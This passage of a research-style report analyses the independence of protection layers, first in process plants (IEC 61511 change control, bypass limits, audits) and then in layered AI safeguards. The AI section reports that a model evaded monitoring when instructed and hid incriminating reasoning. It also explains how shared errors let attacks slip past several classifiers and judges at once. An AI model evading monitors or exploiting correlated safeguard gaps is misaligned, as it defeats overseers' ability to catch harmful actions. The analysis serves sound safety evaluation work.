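Clause 17 of Part 1 of IEC (2003) covers change control. Before anyone modifies an SIS, the company must analyse the effect on functional safety and authorise the work. If the change affects safety, the company must return to the first phase of the safety life cycle that it affects. The records must include tests showing that the change did not harm the unmodified parts. Following the clause would reveal the shared transmitter if somebody recognised the new wire as a change to the SIS, but an engineer repairing the level loop might see it as a control-system job.

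Neither the control-system migration nor the staffing cut modifies an SIS. The first edition of the IEC standard covers changes to the BPCS, other equipment and operating conditions only in a note, which recommends reviewing whether they affect "the nature or frequency of demands" on the SIS. Both changes increase those demands, so a thorough reviewer could find the increase. But a reviewer might check only whether the new controller fails more often than the old one, and not what else now depends on it.

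The second edition is stricter about software. Under the first, a company could avoid a full proof test after changing the SIS program if it reviewed the change and tested part of the system. Derbyshire notes that the company must now carry out a full validation as well as a proof test. It must also plan an impact analysis for any modification.

### A record of dependences and a form that uses it

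A reviewer can't tell whether a change links two layers without knowing what each layer depended on before. The simplest record has one row for each kind of dependence. For a petrol tank, it might look like this:

| | Control loop | High-level alarm | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Tank gauge | Float switch | Level transmitter |
| Logic | Controller 4 | Controller 7 | Safety controller |
| Means of stopping the flow | Inlet valve | Call to the pipeline company | Shut-off valve |
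| Person who responds | None | Control-room operator | None |
| Who calibrates it | Site workshop | Site workshop | Site workshop |
| How staff can disable it | Manual mode | Key 2 | Key 3 |

An entry that appears twice in the same row of the table is a possible shared cause. The only one here is the workshop, which the site may decide to accept if someone else checks each calibration. IEC requires companies to keep current documentation of the hazard and risk assessment "and the related assumptions" (clause 19.2.9). Independence is one of those assumptions, so there is a good case that the clause already requires something like this table.

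The change form then needs a question for each row: will any layer use a different sensor, controller or person after this change, and does another layer in the same scenario already use it? The form has to cover staffing changes, temporary changes and replacement parts with new features. Whoever fills it in needs the record to answer without guessing.

Sites could also make credit conditional on change control. Bridges and colleagues do this for the probability that somebody is near a release. They allow 0.1 for a remote area where workers spend less than an hour a day, but 1 if the site lacks excellent control of changes that affect who is there. By the same reasoning, a site that cannot track changes to its controllers should not claim credit for two alarms just because they were in separate controllers five years ago.

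### Bypass limits and compensating measures

Clause 11.8.4 of the second edition requires the company to define the maximum time an SIS may be in bypass while the process keeps running, and clause 11.8.5 requires compensating measures during the bypass.

A limit on the length of each bypass does not limit the total bypass time. A site with an eight-hour limit could bypass a function for eight hours every month without breaking the limit, which adds up to 96 hours a year. The bypass log should therefore show the total hours for each layer and, separately, the hours when two layers in the same scenario were out together. To calculate the bypass contribution to the shared-cause probability, exclude the hours when the tank was isolated from the second total and divide the rest by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. This calculation assumes that demands are equally likely at any time.

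Compensating measures must also pass the independence tests. If the alarm and trip are both in bypass, a supervisor might tell the control-room operator to watch the gauge more closely, but that doesn't help if the gauge sticks. A person stationed at the tank with a separate way to measure the level and a radio link to the people who control the pumps would be a better safeguard.

Repairs can keep a function in bypass for much longer than its designers assumed. Derbyshire considers the eight-hour repair time in many PFD calculations overly optimistic. Suppose a trip with a PFD of 0.01 needs a new part once in five years and delivery takes three weeks. If the plant keeps running, the trip is out of service about 1.2 per cent of the time, which is more than its PFD. Clause 16.2.12 now requires companies to identify spare parts and have them available.

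### Testing whole layers

IEC requires proof tests of the entire SIS, including the sensor, logic solver and final element, although staff may test the parts at different intervals. Even a complete test of one layer shows little about its independence. For example, after the control-system migration, a technician could test each alarm from sensor to operator and find both working perfectly.

To find the shared controller by testing, staff would have to disable one item and check what still works. They could switch off the controller that runs the level loop while the tank is empty, then raise each alarm's float. The standard requires similar checks during validation, before the hazard is present. Staff must confirm that the BPCS and other connected systems cannot interfere with the SIS, and that the SIS performs as required when it loses power or air. The proof-test clause does not require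 these checks. A site could repeat them after every large change and extend them to alarms.

IEC requires each record of a routine test to name the people who did the test, so an engineer can trace one technician's errors across layers. It also requires visual inspections for unauthorised modifications, which could reveal the extra wire on the transmitter.

Clause 16.3.1.7 of the second edition requires a procedure for reviewing postponed tests. The reviewer should look at all the postponement requests for a scenario together, since one decision can delay the tests of several layers.

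### Comparing actual demands with the worksheet

The first edition required companies to monitor the causes of demands on the SIS, what happened after each demand, and equipment failures found during tests or real demands. The second also requires them to collect demand and reliability data and to check that the assumptions in the hazard and risk studies remain valid (clause 16.2.13). Derbyshire observes that it is still an open question when and how often companies should do that check.

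An unexpected pattern of demands would be a good reason to check independence early. Suppose a depot has 20 tanks like the one in the first worked example. In five years it should see about ten control-loop failures, and operators responding to alarms should stop all but one before the trip has to act. If four of the ten reach the trip, the site should look for something that the alarms share with the control loops. If the operators' response had a PFD of 0.1 independent of the loop failures, four or more would reach the trip only about 1 per cent of the time.

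This comparison works for layers that face frequent demands. Together, the depot's trips would face only about one demand every five years, so a hidden link between an alarm and a trip could last for decades without showing up in the demand records.

### Periodic assessment

The second edition made functional safety assessments compulsory during operation as well as before start-up. Clause 5.2.6.1.10 requires periodic assessments during operation, known as stage 4, and leaves the company to set the interval. A stage 5 assessment covers a modification.

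The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains that an auditor examines whether suitable procedures exist and staff apply them effectively, but does not judge whether the plant has achieved functional safety, which an assessor must do. A site whose change form never mentions shared controllers might therefore pass an audit of how well staff use the form and still lose the independence of its alarms.

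In a stage 4 assessment, the assessor examines records such as bypass logs, alarm analyses and incident reports, and checks that the site has controlled its modifications and kept its hazard and risk assessments up to date. The 61508 Association does not list independence between layers as a separate topic in its summary of this stage, so an assessor would have to raise it while reviewing the risk assessment. The association also warns that judging the quality of a company's management is highly subjective.

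The timing of assessments matters because a hidden link, like a hidden equipment failure, persists until someone finds it. Suppose changes create a link like the shared transmitter once in 20 years on average. If an assessment every five years always finds it, the link is present for about an eighth of the time. The overfill frequency is 50 times higher while the link is present, so the long-run average is about seven times the LOPA value.

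| Control | Average overfill frequency, as a multiple of the LOPA value |
|---|---|
| Assessment every five years | 7 |
| Assessment every year | 2.2 |
| Assessment every five years, and a change form that stops nine links in ten | 1.6 |

The rates are invented, but preventing a link has a real advantage. For the same reason, a stage 5 assessment has to start before anyone begins the modification on site. It can end only after the work is complete and staff have validated the modified system.

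### ANSI/ISA-84.91.03

Most of these clauses apply to the SIS. Many of the layers in a LOPA are alarms and control-system functions with a risk reduction factor of 10, and until recently they had no equivalent standard. In late 2025 the International Society of Automation (ISA) published ANSI/ISA-84.91.03, *Functional Safety: Low Integrity Protection Layers*. It applies to instrumented layers that a company credits with a factor of 10 or less and does not intend to build as an SIS. IEC 61511 calls these BPCS protection layers, and the new term, "low integrity protection layers", avoids a common confusion between the layer and the control system, according to SIS-TECH's *A New Standard* (2025). SIS-TECH is a functional-safety company whose president, Angela Summers, co-chaired the committee.

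Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03* reports that companies relied on these functions in their hazard studies but did not always apply formal change control, bypass control or testing to them. Kevin Klein of Chevron, another co-chair, told the magazine that companies were not neglecting the functions, but "everyone was doing something different". The gap was narrower for testing than for changes and bypasses. ISA's *Identification and Mechanical Integrity of Safety Controls, Alarms, and Interlocks* (2021) already required inspection and testing of instruments classified as safeguards, and documentation of the results.

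Under the new standard, a company must identify the functions it relies on, control changes to them, manage their bypasses and test their performance. It must also keep documents showing that each function will work when needed. ISA also lists written requirements, design and monitoring. These public summaries describe the duties but include no figures, such as a maximum bypass time.

A site that follows the standard would have to put both alarms in the migration example through change control, although neither belongs to an SIS. But ISA leaves the classification of layers and their risk reduction claims to clauses 8 and 9 of IEC 61511-1, and clause 9 contains the rules on dependence. Alarm management, cybersecurity and operator displays each have their own standards. A site could therefore approve the change to each alarm separately and miss the shared controller, unless its change form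 refers the reviewer to clause 9.

Summers expects more scenarios to need a structured evaluation, because many companies ran a LOPA only when they thought they would need an SIS. This left other functions outside any formal programme. Bridges and colleagues, by contrast, worry that extra LOPAs take resources away from looking after existing layers, and they think a competent hazard-study team can identify the layers without a LOPA. A site could address both concerns by making a full inventory of its layers and reserving LOPA for scenarios that are hard to judge.

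The standard's legal force is less clear. Processing Magazine describes compliance as voluntary and says that regulators seldom check it in advance, although investigators may use the standard as a benchmark after an accident. SIS-TECH calls the standard enforceable under process safety management regulations. Both descriptions could be right if regulators come to treat the standard as accepted good practice, but neither cites a case of a regulator doing so.

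### Published audit findings

Published findings are mostly general impressions. SLR Consulting's *Functional Safety Assessment Stage 4* draws on feedback from sites with older safety systems. These sites generally lacked overall functional safety management, verification of the SIS design and monitoring of its performance. A site without performance monitoring cannot compare its actual demands with those assumed in its LOPA. The finding comes without a count of sites and is not specifically about independence.

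Bridges and colleagues report that analysts break the independence rule "occasionally" and seldom on purpose. They see missing validation and audits as a much bigger problem. The British regulators found dependent layers in many of the overfill studies they reviewed, which suggests a higher rate, at least for such studies. Both accounts are mainly about errors in the LOPA itself. To show that layers lost their independence later, an auditor needs evidence that they were once separate, such as an old loop diagram or a change record.

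The most specific figure is the originators' estimate that about two near misses are reported per loss, when they expect 20 to 100. If they are right, only 2 to 10 per cent of near misses are recorded, and most discoveries of failed layers go unrecorded. The evidence is weak. The estimate rests on Bridges's own papers from 2000, 2008 and 2012, so the "current" ratio is at least 14 years old, and the 2026 paper does not give the number of companies, reports or losses behind it.

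The target range is also doubtful. Bridges and colleagues count any demand on the last one or two layers as a near miss. The tank in the first worked example has 1,000 such demands for every overfill, while a scenario with a single layer and a PFD of 0.1 has ten, so no single ratio can suit both. A site would learn more by using its own worksheets to calculate how many demands to expect and comparing that number with its reports.

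Audits can produce better numbers, but they need large samples. For example, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a site meets CCPS's 0.5 per cent limit on closed block valves, auditors would have to make about 600 separate checks without finding a closed valve.

### Evidence that audits preserve independence

These sources support only the claim that people who look for failed or poorly managed layers find them. None compares audited plants with unaudited ones, or examines the same layers twice to see which links appeared in between. The argument that audits preserve independence therefore rests on how audits work, since a link that somebody finds and removes can no longer defeat two layers.

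A rise in the number of links an audit finds could mean that the plant is getting worse or that the auditors are getting better. A fairer study would first record every link at several dozen sites, then assign the sites different audit intervals at random, and after five years send a separate team to count the new links at every site. The change records would show which links a reviewer had approved, which had bypassed the procedure, and which came from changes that nobody thought needed a form.

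A single company could estimate how much its audits miss by having two teams examine the same layers without seeing each other's results. Suppose one team finds 12 links, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 12, so if the teams search independently, it finds about half of all links. Its ten links then imply a total of about 20, of which the two teams together found 16 and missed about four. But two teams with the same training and checklist will tend to overlook the same links, so the true total is probably higher.

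## Applying the criteria to layered AI safeguards

Two audit teams with the same training tend to overlook the same faults, and two AI models trained on much the same text may do so too. AI developers often use one model to check another and describe the result as layers of protection. Nobody appears to have published a LOPA of the safeguards around a language model or assessed them against IEC 61511. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) is the nearest application, but it is about people working with AI in process plants. It combines the usual LOPA formula with Bayesian networks, which can represent how one failure changes the probability of another.

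### How two developers describe their layers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two ways this could cause severe harm: a malicious user could direct the model, or the model could attack something without permission. OpenAI's safeguards include:

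- Training the model to refuse harmful requests and stay within its authorised task.
- Classifiers, which flag suspected misuse. Some of them read the model's internal activity instead of its text.
- Account controls. The model refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, and at first only a small group of testers can use its advanced cybersecurity abilities.
- A monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In some products, it may ask the user to review the action before the task continues.
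- Offline detection, which looks for misuse outside the live conversation.

OpenAI calls the detection of misaligned actions "a second layer of defense" behind the model's training, but the post does not estimate how often the two fail together. It does report results for single layers. In a test with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, also includes jailbreak tests run without the production classifiers. OpenAI says these tests measure "one layer of robustness".

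According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic runs prompts to its Claude Fable 5 model through classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI development.

### OpenAI's layers against the LOPA tests

At a minimum, Primatech requires a safeguard to be effective, independent and auditable. Whether OpenAI's layers meet the first two tests depends on the scenario:

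| Layer | A malicious user asks for an attack | The model attacks without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Possible credit | None, because its failure is the initiating event |
| Stricter refusals for risky accounts | Part of the training layer | Part of the training layer |
| Misuse classifiers | Possible credit | Doubtful if the user's request is harmless |
| Monitor of the model's reasoning | Doubtful, as it looks for a different problem | Doubtful, because the failed model writes the reasoning |
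| Monitor of the model's actions | Doubtful, as it looks for a different problem | Possible credit |
| User's review of a paused task | None, because the user started the scenario | Possible credit |
| Offline detection | Probably too late for the first attack | Probably too late for the first attack |

If the model acts without permission, asking the same model to judge its own output would be like crediting a control system as protection against its own failure. Under the IEC rule on BPCS credit, at most one more layer could depend on the failed system. A separate monitor is better, but if it reads the model's reasoning, it is like an alarm that takes its signal from the gauge that has just failed.

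This dependence is a practical concern. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra also sometimes evaded monitoring when testers instructed it to. These tests are more useful for LOPA than an average over ordinary tasks, because the monitor matters only when the model is already doing something wrong. OpenAI also found that Astra stays within its permissions more reliably than its predecessor. The new version therefore strengthened one layer and weakened another, and a management-of-change review would have to update both failure probabilities.

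The model's actions are a separate source of evidence, because a command sent to another company's server is visible regardless of what the model wrote beforehand. But each step in a harmful sequence of actions can look acceptable on its own, which is one reason OpenAI now monitors whole sequences.

The stricter refusals for risky accounts are not a separate layer, because OpenAI trained them into the same model. They work like a second alarm set point on the same gauge. The user's review fails the work-group rule in the first scenario, since the person who asked for the attack would also approve it.

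To credit two classifiers separately, an analyst would need to know which base model and training examples each was built from. If both learned from the same collection of known attacks, an unfamiliar attack could get past both, just as one closed valve can cut off two level transmitters on the same pipe. A single team that defines harm, chooses the examples and sets the thresholds for every layer is an organizational common cause. If the team doesn't recognize a type of attack as dangerous, none of its layers will be designed to stop it.

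Developers also combine several training techniques, but these may not be independent layers because the same conditions could defeat more than one of them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques against seven such conditions. They judged that training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training under a weaker model's supervision were all vulnerable to the same five. The comparison rests on argument, not measurement, so it can identify likely common causes but not their probabilities.

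Tests can share faults with the layers they check. OpenAI used AI attackers both to train Astra and to write test prompts, which resembles calibrating and testing an instrument with the same reference gauge. To reduce this problem, it took half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes about 4,100 simulated sessions that another AI model reviewed for misleading behaviour by Claude. If the reviewer shares Claude's blind spots, Claude can wrongly pass the review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same danger in software development, where similar models may write a flaw and then fail to defend against it or test for it.

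### Experiments on shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60 per cent on the first leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent by chance, and 42 per cent on the second, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

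Models from different suppliers can still make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Kim and colleagues start from questions that both models got wrong, so their main figure measures how similar the errors are. LOPA instead requires an estimate of how often one layer fails when another has failed. The similarity matters when one model grades another's work, because a judge that has made the same mistake will accept the wrong answer. They found that judges overrated less accurate models for this reason.

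In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. In a separate experiment, nine judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41 per cent).

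Neither study tested safety filters, and both used models that are now old. But if the trend has continued, a developer that upgrades two layers could make them less independent even as each becomes more accurate.

Studies from 2026 express dependence as an effective number of judges. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, this is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

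*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 numerical estimates from one small model were typically equivalent to 1.08 independent ones. These figures measure the benefit of averaging several answers, but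 in a stack where any layer can block a harmful action, the developer needs to know how often every layer misses one.

### Experiments on stacked safeguards

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for AI agents, which can run commands and change files. The study tested five safeguards on the same 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for patterns. The other four were language models, three from Anthropic's Claude family and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

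The table shows how many of the 560 harmful actions got past every safeguard in a combination. The predictions come from multiplying the safeguards' individual miss rates. A referral to a human counts as a miss.

| Safeguards | Predicted misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 8.3 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | 6.0 | 27 |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 8.5 | 7 |
| Three Claude models | 1.6 | 32 |
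| Three Claude models and GPT-5.5 | 0.16 | 19 |
| Rules and all four models | 0.02 | 2 |

Haiku missed 14 per cent of the harmful actions overall but 57 per cent of those that Opus had missed, so its risk reduction factor as a second layer was less than 2, not 7. In the shared-cause formula, this corresponds to a common cause behind more than half of Opus's misses. Using a model from another company barely helped, but adding the rules to the four models cut the misses from 19 to 2. The contrast holds however referrals are counted. If they count as catches, Haiku and Opus together miss 5.2 per cent of harmful actions, against a predicted 1.1 per cent, while the rules and Opus together miss 1.3 per cent, against a predicted 1.4 per cent.

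This is good evidence for combining different kinds of safeguard, but it does not show that rules and models are independent. The results did not pass Yang's statistical test for independence. On another team's collection of dangerous commands, pairs made up of a rule set and a model were only about halfway between full dependence and independence.

Improving one layer may not improve the stack. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule layer alone missed a fifth fewer harmful actions, but no combination of three models and the rules caught more than before. The new rules caught only actions that those models already stopped.

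Some of the dependence arises because certain actions are hard for every model to judge, much as a bad site raises the PFD of every protection layer in a plant. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32 to 62 per cent of the dependence, depending on the method. To the extent that difficulty is the cause, replacing one judge with a similar one would not help much.

The results also show why a layer needs a clear boundary. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if the human stops all of them and 9.8 per cent if the human stops none. A developer that uses the lower figure has already counted the human reviewer and can't add human review as another layer.

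Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around two small open models against attackers that adapted to each defence. They separate three questions that a developer might confuse:

- Can an attacker get the same kind of harmful help past each safeguard, using a different prompt each time?
- Do two safeguards miss the same prompt?
- Can an attacker get through the assembled stack?

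Success rates estimated from tests of single safeguards were lower than the measured rate against the full stack in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The shared failures could not be attributed to particular pairs of safeguards, partly because some harmful requests were easier to get past all of them. The target models were much weaker than those of 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

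### Where the analogy fails

Unlike an overfilling petrol tank, an attacker can search for conditions under which several safeguards fail together. Tantawy and colleagues had to drop the assumption that plant control and safety systems are independent once they considered cyberattacks, and AI safeguards face the same problem all the time. Yang's five safeguards together missed only two of 560 actions, but an attacker who finds one such action can use it repeatedly. Yang did not test adaptive attackers and warns developers not to rely on the results as protection against them.

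A safeguard's failure probability also depends on the attacker. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, one type of attack succeeded 3 per cent of the time against a safety classifier, and another succeeded 19 per cent of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. An analyst who used the first figure as the PFD would underestimate the classifier's failure probability against the second type of attack by a factor of about six.

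Failure probabilities change with the input too. Yang's rules missed about 6 per cent of harmful actions in two collections and 53 per cent in a third, which covered cloud systems and other areas the rules were not written for. Relief valves also behave differently with different fluids, but the fluid in a pipe seldom changes as quickly as the requests to a general-purpose model.

New versions of a model can change the miss rate again. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 17 per cent of the harmful actions and Sonnet 4.6 missed 4 per cent, a difference that Yang attributes mostly to the version. It can also be difficult to tell which version is in use. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus, but a different version answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field in the log. A plant would have the same problem if a supplier replaced a trip's sensor halfway through a proof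 test without telling anyone.

Demand rates are the least certain input. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, while work on the most advanced AI usually considers dangers beyond any particular application. A depot can count its fuel deliveries, but an AI developer doesn't know how many people will try a new kind of attack next year.

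Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a safeguard fails on 1 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer. OpenAI's system card reports how often the model resists every one of a given number of attempts, which is more informative than a single PFD. To turn this into an accident frequency, an analyst would still need to estimate how many attackers there are and how long each will persist.

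### Qualitative tests and rough numbers

These problems support using LOPA's questions without its multiplication. An analyst can see without a PFD that a malicious user should not approve his or her own request, or that a monitor may depend on reasoning written by the model it is checking. A multiplied figure could also do harm if a developer released a model because of it. For the four language models in Yang's study, multiplication gives a predicted rate of one miss in about 3,600 harmful actions, but the actual rate was one in 29.

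The case for measuring dependence is that qualitative tests can't show how much it matters. Yang found that two models from different companies were almost as dependent as two from the same company, even though they might reasonably pass a review of their suppliers and architecture. Rough measurements can also help a developer choose between designs. In Yang's study, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude models cut their joint misses from 32 to 19, while adding the rules instead cut them to 4. When Yang repeated the tests with other versions of the Claude models, the individual miss rates changed, but pairs of language models were still much more dependent than a model paired with the rules.

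A developer can calculate an upper limit on the probability that all layers fail together without measuring how dependent they are. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses an illustrative care robot whose three layers fail with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. If the failures were independent, the probability of all three failing together would be 0.0004, but the paper assumes 0.004. As with plant layers, this probability cannot exceed the failure probability of the most reliable layer, 0.05. If 0.05 would be unacceptable, the developer needs evidence about joint failures before relying on a lower figure.

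The case is therefore stronger for measuring joint failures directly and using them to compare designs than for using them to predict how often a catastrophe will occur. Developers can run every layer on the same cases, including those that an earlier layer would normally block, and publish how many cases get past every layer. They would also have to attack the layers working together, because a fixed set of cases cannot represent an attacker who adapts.

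The samples have to be large. In one of Yang's collections, no harmful action that got past the rules also got past any of the models, but the collection contained only 129 harmful actions, and the rules' developers had used it to tune the rules. Even without that tuning, zero joint misses in 129 cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a claimed joint miss rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmful cases without a joint miss, and the result would apply only to similar attacks on the same versions of the safeguards.
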